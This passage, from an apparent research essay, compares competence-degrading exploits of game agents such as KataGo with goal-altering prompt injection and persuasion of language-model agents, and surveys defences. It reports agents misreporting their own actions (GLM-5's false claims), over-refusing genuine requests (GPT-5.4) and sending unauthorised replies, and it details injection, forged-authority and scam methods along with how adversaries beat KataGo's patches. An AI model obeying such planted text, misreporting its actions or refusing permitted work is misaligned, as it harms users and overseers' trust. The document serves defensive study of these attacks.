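In the report of a leaking fridge, the attacker told the robot to put the food in the garbage can instead. The robot rarely managed this, but it also put nothing in the fridge. The attacker tried to redirect the robot but only stopped it from working. Since the robot's false belief was about the fridge, this is best described as a competence-degrading exploit.

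When this report appeared in the task description, the robot attempted none of the attacker's actions, which Nagaraja and colleagues take to mean that it ignored the report. But the robot can't have ignored the report entirely, because it also completed none of the user's task. An evaluation that counted only the attacker's successes would have missed this harm.

The override claim redirected the robot, but it pursued the new goal badly. It abandoned the food almost immediately, before exploring the kitchen, and usually couldn't find the second object to break. With the contamination notice, it explored first, broke more objects, and always returned to its assigned task afterwards.

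A brief change of goal can permanently limit how well an agent does its original task, even if the agent returns to it. In another task, the robot had to store three items, including the mug. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to store it. In all five runs where the contamination notice came through its observations, it stored the other two items but could no longer store the mug.

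By the researchers' count, the attacker achieved its goal in 35 of the 50 single-robot runs in the table. That count must include runs in which the robot broke only one object, because the robot completed only 45% of the attacker's actions on average.

They also tested teams of two robots, both controlled by a single call to the model at each step:

| Robot that received the contamination notice | User's task completed | Attacker's actions completed |
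|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | not applicable |
| First | 87% | 80% |
| Second | 47% | 80% |

When only the first robot received the notice, the model tended to assign the breaking to the second robot and keep the first working on the food. In three of the five runs, the team carried out the attack and still finished the whole task, so a user who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing. With five runs per row, the rise from 67% to 87% could easily be chance.

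In a later test, the researchers gave each robot its own call to the model, although the robots still shared a memory. The first robot received a notice that the egg was contaminating the food. In four of five runs, the second robot started saying that it went to the fridge to protect the food from contamination, but it broke the egg in only one run, after finishing its task.

### Errors that look like ordinary work

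The two kinds of attack are hardest to tell apart when the attacker's goal is very close to the user's. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this near-target prompt injection in *On Task, Off Track*. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and an instruction planted in the planning notes gets the assistant to write 11 a.m. The rest of the announcement is correct.

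They define near targets with a measure d of how much two outcomes differ. If y* is a legitimate outcome and D is the set of incorrect or harmful ones, the near targets are all outcomes y in D for which

d(y, y*) ≤ ε

where ε is a small distance. In practice, they didn't calculate d. They had a language model propose small changes to a correct answer, along with instructions meant to produce them, and then checked whether the changes were really wrong or harmful.

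They compared these attacks with fixed ones whose aims had little to do with the task, such as getting the user to log in to an unrelated site. Each attacker had three attempts per task, and success required the specified deviation to appear with the attack and not without it. These are the success rates on language tasks such as answering questions and summarising:

| Model | Fixed target | Incorrect near target | Harmful near target |
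|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, yet it did no better than most of the other models against incorrect near targets. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and Gong and colleagues did not test whether more reasoning would help. Human auditors agreed that 91.3% of a sample of the incorrect targets were real errors, so invalid targets can't explain most of the gap.

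In tasks where agents used tools, attacks with incorrect near targets succeeded between 7.5% and 43.4% of the time, while attacks with fixed targets succeeded at most 6.3% of the time. This comparison is less reliable because a near-target attack usually needed only the specified tool call to succeed, whereas a fixed-target attack also had to change the simulated environment in the intended way.

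One likely reason for the difference is that the near targets were much closer to the correct answers than the fixed targets were, as measured by SecAlign's own probabilities. A small influence may therefore have been enough to change the model's output. Models may also have learned to reject text that obviously departs from the task without learning to check the details of text that fits it.

In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50, and the attacker plants text that gets the agent to schedule 51. A careless agent could also schedule 51 by misreading the amount, but it would be unlikely to arrive at the attacker's exact figure by chance, so a match is good evidence that the planted text caused the error. The match does not show whether the agent obeyed the text or only believed it.

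An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing an instruction to pay 51 separately from a false statement that the subscription now costs 51. If only the instruction worked, the agent would have let a stranger change its task. If only the statement worked, the agent would have been trying to pay the right amount. If both worked, the experimenter could not tell from the payment record alone which kind of attack had taken place.

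## Whether training can make a game agent hard to exploit

The robots in Gleave's experiments were never very capable, so their weakness might have been ordinary clumsiness. KataGo is a better test of whether training can remove such weaknesses, because it plays Go far better than any human and its developer, David Wu, began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. The most thorough study of the results is *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues. Several of them had also worked on the original attack.

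### Why Go should be a favourable case

An attacker in Go has few options, since every turn is either a pass or a stone on one of 361 points. The game is also zero-sum, so ordinary self-play is already adversarial. The defenders knew what they were defending against. A person who understands the ring attack can easily teach a novice to stop it by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

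Tseng and colleagues add that making a Go program robust need not weaken its ordinary play. An image classifier may rely on features that help with normal pictures but are easy to manipulate, so making it robust can lower its normal accuracy. In Go, a perfect player cannot be exploited, so the strongest possible program would also be the most robust. But that argument only covers perfect play, and a network of limited size may still get worse at common positions when it trains on rare ones.

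Near-perfect play can make a Go agent hard to exploit on very small boards. Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, and none of the study's adversaries could make its characteristic attack work on a board smaller than 11×11. The researchers don't expect AI systems to come that close to perfection at complex real-world tasks, so they focused on the full 19×19 board.

### Three definitions of robustness

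It isn't obvious what "robust" should mean for an agent, and Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to predict the program's mistakes, but the observer gives no hint about what to play. The improvement also has to be intentional, so it doesn't count when a beginner makes an unnecessary move that happens to block an adversary.

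Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a policy π and a number p between 0 and 1, it is

C(π, p) = min { cost of training a : a beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games }

where the adversary a may use no more computation per move than π does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since a cheaper attack may exist. At p = 0.5, the cost can't exceed that of training π itself, because a copy of π would win half its games. It falls to zero if the attacker can steal π's weights.

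The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program overcomes an adversary as it gets more search. As a baseline, the researchers had each program play a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. A program is not robust in this sense if it needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat this copy.

### Training on hand-made positions

To defend against the ring attack, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions based on it, and KataGo played both sides from there. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. After two months, Wu reported in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions.

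Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that KataGo had mostly improved in positions a few moves before the capture, and that the learning still had to spread backward to earlier positions. Until then, an attacker could probably still win by making the ring's capture unavoidable many moves before it happened.

By May 2023, KataGo was beating the old adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues continued training that adversary against the new network, and it recovered to win 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng's group then attacked two later networks. The last column gives each adversary's training cost as a share of its victim's, including the cost of any earlier adversary it started from:

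| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
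| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The original attack costs 10% here, not the 14% that Wang's group gave, because Tseng's group estimates that KataGo's own training cost more.)

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves. Wu later found that older networks misjudge these positions too, so training on rings probably didn't create the weakness.

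More search largely stops the gift attack, because the disaster always comes a few moves after the gift, but in a ring attack the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Pelrine found the same when he copied the attacks by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, reports that his gift attack worked only when KataGo had a single visit. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

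In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attack's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the larger ring attack, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor), about 0.7% of what KataGo's training took. Each patch worked against the attacks it was based on, but modest retraining of the adversary produced a new attack.

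### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have seen too few attacks, so Tseng and colleagues put the undefended 2022 network through nine rounds of training. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved network.

With 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. With enough search, it also kept beating the earlier ones. The researchers tested the final victim against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained on, and against two others that they trained separately. A real attacker would be in much the same position as these two, with no access to the intermediate victims:

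| Attack on the final victim | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Separate adversary, started before it had learned to attack rings | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Separate adversary, started from the original ring attack | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Same adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

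All three attacks use rings, even though one adversary started from a version that did not yet attack rings. The adversaries' search of 600 visits doesn't explain the wins at 512 visits, because the two separate adversaries still won some games without search.

The training also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games by playing good Go, a higher win rate than the ninth adversary's. Training that KataGo had taken 77% as much compute as training the final victim. The loss of strength was small, since the final victim was still clearly superhuman, but the training protected it only partially.

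### Replacing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program trained only by playing itself, without hand-made positions. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website.

A retrained ring adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In total, the adversary took 467% as much compute to train as the transformer, mainly because the transformer had received so little training compared with KataGo. The retraining alone took about 73% as much compute as the transformer's training. Before retraining, the adversary had taken 393% as much and won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

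The transformer's error was also specific to rings. In an 11×11 position that Black was winning, the program, using 512 visits, estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The program's vulnerability appeared early in training and grew as it got stronger. A much deeper transformer might do better, but Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because the small boards should already have made it easier for this transformer to take in the whole position.

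### Why the defences did not generalise

A person would recognise all these rings as the same trick. One adversary builds a large group inside the ring and another builds a tiny one, but the same defence works against both. An amateur can defend correctly almost every time, so none of the defended programs is human-robust. The programs apparently learned to handle the kinds of ring they had trained on without learning what all rings have in common.

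The transformer had already cast doubt on the part of Wu's explanation about convolution. The nine-round victim casts doubt on the other part, the rarity of large rings, because nearly a fifth of its new training games included ring attacks. Rarity could still matter in the sense that those attacks lacked variety, since the games came from one adversary at a time.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play encourages too little exploration, but mostly because they ruled out other explanations. The programs also all use deep learning, and the study includes no strong Go program that learned without self-play for comparison.

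The transformer's one loss to a professional fits their suspicion. The transformer went wrong in a notoriously complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed, until Wu added hand-made positions from the opening to the training games. That fix may have worked because an opening has far fewer variations than a ring.

Some of the failures may have more to do with search. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the gift attack and one of the separate ring attacks push the collapse just beyond the reach of KataGo's search. Wu replied that the second was still a ring attack and doubted that its particular form meant much.

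### Whether attacks became more expensive and weaker

These results can also be read more optimistically. The undefended KataGo still lost 72% of its games with ten million visits, whereas the nine-round victim lost 42% with 65,536 and almost never lost to the separate adversaries with 4,096. Beating the nine-round victim under deep search also required an adversary trained with 26% as much compute as its victim, up from 10%. Defending against fixed attacks took relatively little compute. The nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks, so a developer with a large enough collection of attacks might be able to train an agent to resist them all.

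Search and training also seem to work well together. Raising the nine-round victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the computation that one of the separate adversaries needed. But the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker only has to train once.

The evidence from KataGo's official networks is less encouraging. The successful ring attacks took 10%, 13%, 13% and 9% as much compute as training their victims, with no clear upward trend. The May 2024 network also lost more often at 65,536 visits than the December 2023 network had. This was partly because the newer attack was stronger. It won 35% of games against the December network at that depth, compared with 27% for the earlier attack. Both networks were already superhuman at 64 visits, and they lost these games with about a thousand times as much search.

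An adversary that stops improving is also weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, but its attack still worked at 65,536. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Its training used about 22% as much compute as that network's. The defences have clearly made some attacks harder, but the best attacks still win far too often for anyone who needs the program to be reliable.

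### Other ways to make a game agent robust

Because finding attacks takes the most resources, Tseng and colleagues recommend faster methods that produce a greater variety of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for many different situations that expose an agent's weaknesses without training an adversary. Developers would still have to train the agent on those situations in a way that generalises. Tseng and colleagues also suggest making victims learn more from each attack, but they know of no existing method for training Go programs that does this.

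Training against a population of strategies could also replace self-play. In one method, each new policy learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, which should make it harder to keep a weakness that the usual opponent never exploits. Another possibility is the method DeepNash used to learn the board game Stratego, designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is vastly larger than Go's, so the size of Go alone may not rule this method out, but the study did not try either approach on Go.

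A developer could also let KataGo keep learning while an attacker trains against it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target. But people would then be using a program that had changed since they tested it.

In September 2026, after these experiments, KataGo's training site reported that official training was going well with new transformer models. Nobody seems to have published a test of these models against a freshly trained adversary, or a newer study of comparable depth on any other superhuman game program. The earlier results don't show how the new models would do, because Tseng's transformer had never trained on hand-made ring positions, and the official networks that had trained on them were convolutional. If Wu still includes those positions in training, the new models combine two defences that each failed separately.

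## Defending an agent that must still listen to reasons

KataGo would lose nothing if it stopped falling for rings, because no honest opponent relies on that mistake. Dana's assistant is harder to defend, because the false claims that mislead it look just like the approvals, corrections and warnings she would want it to act on. If Leo writes that the concert hall has changed the delivery time, the assistant should probably update her calendar. Ignoring everything outsiders wrote would protect the assistant from Leo's tricks, but it would also miss the new delivery time.

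### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can fully escape this dilemma. They call the main version of their argument informal. It has four steps:

1. An action such as sending a file is appropriate only in some circumstances, for instance if the user has approved it.
2. An attacker can falsely claim that those circumstances hold.
3. If the agent has no way of checking, the false claim looks the same to it as a true one.
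4. An agent that accepts such claims will therefore carry out some attacks, and an agent that rejects them will block some legitimate requests.

The same steps apply when the attacker argues from the user's interests. An email might urge the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker who made it up could send the same email.

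An appendix proves part of this. Suppose that two situations give the agent exactly the same information, including its memory and the results of any checks. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is wrong. The agent's policy can depend only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability x in both:

P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the appropriate action) = x + (1 − x) = 1

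At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more.

The theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in any particular deployment. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, that depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. They predict that the problem will become more common as agents become more autonomous. The theorem also doesn't account for how often each situation comes up or how serious each error is, so a policy's errors could still be rare or minor.

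### How much the argument rules out

An agent can tell the two situations apart by checking the claims it receives. The forged messages that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 supposedly quoted the user, and an assistant with access to the user's sent mail could look for the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new stories, while each method of checking covers only some of them. For example, a forger could claim that the user gave permission by phone.

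That reply works best against a defender who tries to check every story. A defender can instead restrict the actions an agent can take. An email assistant has only a few tools that can do serious harm, however many stories it might be told, and software can require the user's confirmation before the assistant uses them. The assistant then doesn't need to know whether a story is true. This makes it less autonomous, so the argument still holds for fully autonomous agents, but many users could accept a few confirmation requests.

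Limited permissions make mistakes cheaper. In the earlier payment example, a genuine payment gained the user 100 and a fraudulent one lost 1,000. If a fraudulent payment loses L, paying is worthwhile only when the probability that the request is genuine exceeds

L / (100 + L)

With L at 1,000, the agent has to be about 91% sure. If the bank holds payments for a day, the user can recover most of the money, so L falls to 100 and the agent has to be only 50% sure. The delay doesn't help the agent recognise a lie, but it lets the agent act on claims it is less sure of.

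Wrongful refusals can also do little harm. An assistant that declines to confirm a meeting can report the request to its user, who can approve it an hour later. Refusals do more harm when a request is urgent, or when they are so frequent that the user stops relying on the assistant.

### Detectors and safety training

A developer could try to avoid the trade-off by filtering out attacks before the agent reads them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on their 4,200 pairs of emails, each pair containing one email with a claim of authority and one without. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

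The researchers made the test hard on purpose by banning the overt commands that such classifiers learn to recognise and by having both versions of each email mention an assistant or an automated reply. A classifier trained on similar pairs might well learn to spot claims of authority, but it would see only the email, so it would flag true claims along with false ones. OpenAI similarly argues that a filter between an agent and the outside world has to detect a lie when it faces a well-developed attack, often without the necessary context.

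Safety training gave a stranger result. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, the version that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. These are the shares of emails to which each model sent a reply:

| What the user allowed | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reading and summarising only | Makes no such claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |
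| Replying | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Replying | Makes no such claim | 97.3% | 99.7% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies, but the claim of authority changed its rate by only about three points. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to send email in general, rather than more likely to defer to claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign learned to resist only text that looks like a typical injection, or that its training assumed an agent should never act on outside text, which conflicted with the test's instructions. The second suggestion is puzzling, because a model trained on that assumption should have sent fewer replies. The test's instructions to send emails directly when appropriate may also have raised both models' rates.

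The two models were also told to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections that people had written for a public competition. Neither model sent anything. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so the training had made the model worse at warning its user. This result comes from only one trained model, though, and OpenAI credits its own safety training with stopping most of the attacks it knows of.

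### Teaching agents to check before they pay

He and colleagues tested two defences against the scams in SEA. One was a safety prompt, five rules added to the agent's standing instructions. The rules told it to verify who was asking before any transfer, never to enter passwords on outside pages, to check links independently, not to let urgency override safety, and to cross-check claims with the user's contacts. The other was a training method called META-SEA, which they applied to Qwen3-8B. These are the scammer's success rates:

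| Agent | Chinese, conversation | Chinese, with commands | English, conversation | English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 41.3% | 53.1% |

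The safety prompt reduced the number of Chinese-language scams GPT-5.4 fell for from 29 out of 160 to one. When the scammer added overt commands, the model fell for 72 even with the prompt, and on English scams with such commands the prompt made almost no difference. The protection may have been so fragile because the safety rules and the commands to disregard them are both text in the agent's context.

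With the safety prompt, GLM-5 made 221 false claims about its own actions in the Chinese tasks, up from 187 without it. He et al. conclude that the model learned to talk about safety instead of checking. But it also checked 31.8% of the claims it could have checked, up from 15.3%, so it was talking about safety more and checking more. In the English tasks, the number of false claims hardly changed.

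The researchers also measured what the defences did to genuine requests. In these tests, the user's real contacts asked for reasonable things and confirmed them when the agent checked. There were 40 such requests in Chinese:

| Agent | Carried out | Carried out after checking | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
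| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 fell for almost none of the Chinese scams, but it also refused more than half of the genuine requests. GLM-5 and the trained Qwen3-8B show that an agent can become harder to scam by checking first, without refusing nearly as much, though both still fell for more than a third of the scams.

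In META-SEA, GPT-5.4 wrote scam scripts, played the scammer against Qwen3-8B and revised the scripts based on the results. After each turn, the training rewarded Qwen3-8B for checking a claim or resisting pressure and penalized it for dangerous actions such as transfers. The training also included genuine requests, so the model couldn't earn the most reward by refusing everything. The feedback after each turn seems to have been important. In a smaller test with 40 scams, a version that received feedback only on whole conversations checked 14.2% of claims, compared with 25.2% for the full method.

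The trained model's average loss per Chinese task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥562, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The scams in the final evaluation used human-written scripts that were not used in training, but GPT-5.4 played the scammer in both training and evaluation. The evaluation also did not include a new attacker trained against the finished model, which is how researchers kept defeating KataGo's defences.

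### Limiting what a convinced agent can do

OpenAI designs ChatGPT on the assumption that some attacks will convince it. The company uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In Radware's attack, the source was the incoming email and the sink was the agent's ability to open a web address with an employee's data attached. An assistant that has to read email can't remove the source, so the defence has to control the sink.

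ChatGPT's control, called Safe Url, detects when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker, and in that comparison Safe Url corresponds to software that caps refunds, however good the customer's story is. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often Safe Url catches a transfer or interrupts a legitimate one.

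Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes similar controls in OpenAI's Atlas browser. One mode requires the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments, and another lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. The company said publicly that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Security researcher Charlie Eriksen told Nolan he doubted that the benefits were worth the risk for everyday users until such systems had much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

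Asking the user to confirm an action also works only if the user notices what is wrong with it. A user would probably stop a transfer of employee records to an unknown site, but might approve a payment of 51 that should have been 50. If the agent asks too often, users may start approving requests without reading them.

### Keeping trusted and untrusted data apart

Software can also enforce limits by tracking where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) attaches labels to data that record whether it is trusted and who may read it. Suppose that Dana, the caterer and the choir's doctor may read the singers' allergies, and that Dana, the caterer and Leo may read the cake order. Only people on both lists may read a document that combines the two:

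{Dana, caterer, doctor} ∩ {Dana, caterer, Leo} = {Dana, caterer}

If Leo persuades the assistant to send him that document, the software can block the transfer under a rule that lets the assistant send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this rule permitted flow.

Trust labels are harder to use because anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. After reading one stranger's email, the agent could no longer make a trusted decision. A common solution is to store the email in a variable that the planning model can pass along without reading. The planner then can't be persuaded by anything in the email, but it also can't change its plan in response to legitimate content, such as a genuine approval.

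*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that agents often need to follow new instructions in outside data, for instance when a web page explains how to use a service. It also warns that an attacker's data can do harm even if the agent obeys no outside instructions. A forged invoice with the wrong account number could cause such harm.

Another design, described in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), has one agent read untrusted text and pass a structured summary to a second agent, which holds the dangerous tools. In the paper's tests, 63.7% of injections still made it into the summaries. The summary's structure is meant to stop the second agent from acting on these injections, but this protection would weaken if attackers learned to fit instructions into its fields.

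*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a defense that limits what an influenced agent can do, without trying to prevent the influence. The agent acts by writing code, and a compiler rejects any code that goes beyond the agent's permissions. A persuasive message can still redirect the agent within those permissions, so the protection depends on how narrow they are.

Strict labels can gradually make a system useless, because restrictions accumulate as data spreads. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this process, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They found that the loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the system's parts were connected and which agents had which tools. Better design alone could not fully prevent it, so they call for ways to declassify data, meaning to deliberately remove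 its restrictions. Someone or something then has to judge when that is safe, and if a language model does so, attackers will try to persuade it.

Preventing an agent from disclosing any information may be the wrong standard, since many tasks require it to tell outsiders something. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead counts an agent as secure if an attacker who injects text learns nothing about the user's data that they could not also learn from a reference agent.

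### When a question opens a new route

Asking the user when unsure protects an agent only if the answer really comes from the user. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) removed one detail that only the user could supply, such as a recipient, from tasks in email, messaging, travel and banking. The agent had to ask for it, and the answer contained both the missing detail and the attacker's instructions. For comparison, they also gave the agent the complete task and put the same attack in an ordinary tool result.

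Attacks on OpenAI's o3 succeeded 1.8% of the time through the tool result and 34.0% of the time through the answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2.2% and 35.7%. For Claude Opus 4.7, both rates were near zero. Agents often carried out both the user's task and the attacker's, apparently because they mistook the extra instructions for part of the answer they had requested.

Asking a question did not make agents more gullible in general. When Sehwag and colleagues put the attack in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question, the success rate rose by a few points for the Gemini models but fell for DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen3 models. Whether the attack arrived in the answer to the question mattered more. A filter that removed suspicious passages lowered the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash only from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the agent's tools lowered it to 23.9%.

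The experiment assumes that an attacker can write into the answer. A confirmation button that only the user can press would not have this weakness, so developers have good reason to protect the answer channel more carefully than incoming email.

### Training for good and bad persuasion

An agent that has learned only to resist may resist corrections too. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded which replies led to correct answers. They trained other models to prefer those replies. One version learned only from cases where a model should have kept its answer, another only from cases where it should have changed its answer, and a third from an equal mix.

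They tested each version on conversations in which the other speaker argued for either a wrong answer or the right one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep correct answers here, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. Balanced training, which taught both skills, improved both, so a model can learn to resist bad arguments without becoming less open to good ones.

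This success may not carry over to an email assistant. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that, after balanced training, a smaller model switched answers when it assigned the proposed answer a higher probability than its own. That works for trivia because the model has learned something about the answer in training. An email assistant may have to judge whether Dana approved Leo's request this morning, and its training contains no information about that.

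Evaluations also need to measure both resistance to unjustified pressure and responsiveness to good reasons. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a test of resistance alone can't distinguish an agent that resists all pressure from one that resists only unjustified pressure. In SEA, GPT-5.4 looked like one of the safest agents until He and colleagues gave it genuine requests.

### Correction by argument

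An amateur who sees a ring forming can't warn KataGo. Its developer has to retrain it, and months of retraining only partly worked. Dana can correct her assistant with a sentence and explain why if it has misunderstood its job. But Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that training models to resist persuasion could make them more stubborn and so harder to control.

It is reasonable for an agent to let only its user and developer correct its instructions, but much less reasonable for it to ignore what everyone else says about the facts. To check a story, the agent must be open to persuasion by outsiders. In SEA's easier scams, for example, the agent can phone the user's real mother, who says that she is fine and not in any hospital. That call protects the user only if the agent believes her over the person it has been writing to.

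A possible compromise is to let outsiders' claims make the agent more cautious but never extend its permissions. The agent could then stop a payment because of the mother's denial, but could not make one because of the scammer's story. Attackers could still use false warnings to block genuine payments, much as the false report of a leaking fridge kept a robot from storing the food.

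## What the difference means for threat models

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they have, what they want and how much harm they could do. KataGo's would include anyone who can practise on a public copy and then play against it. The threat model for Dana's assistant has to include anyone who can email her. The table compares the two kinds of attack in their most studied forms.

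| | Competence-degrading exploit of a game agent | Goal-altering persuasion of a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary play, after practice against a frozen copy | A message or document that the agent will read |
| Skill | Machine learning to find the exploit, much less to reuse it | Ordinary writing, helped by knowledge of the user |
| Cost of discovery | For KataGo, from 0.13% (passing) to 14% (rings) of its own training computation | Often one email, otherwise a few dozen automated attempts |
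| Control over the outcome | The victim fails at its task | The agent may take an action the attacker chose |
| Victim's ability | Great ability did not prevent the failure | Greater ability makes a persuaded agent more useful |
| Victim's permissions | Irrelevant in a board game, important in a vehicle | Limit what the attacker can gain |
| Visibility | Obvious once the victim has lost, rarely before | May look like ordinary work, but the text often stays in a log |
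| Transfer | Weak without adaptation, good once people learn the idea | The best forged emails also worked in most scenarios on three other models |
| Repair | Months of retraining, which new adversaries overcame | A correction or a tighter limit, until someone invents a new story |

### Access, cost and delay

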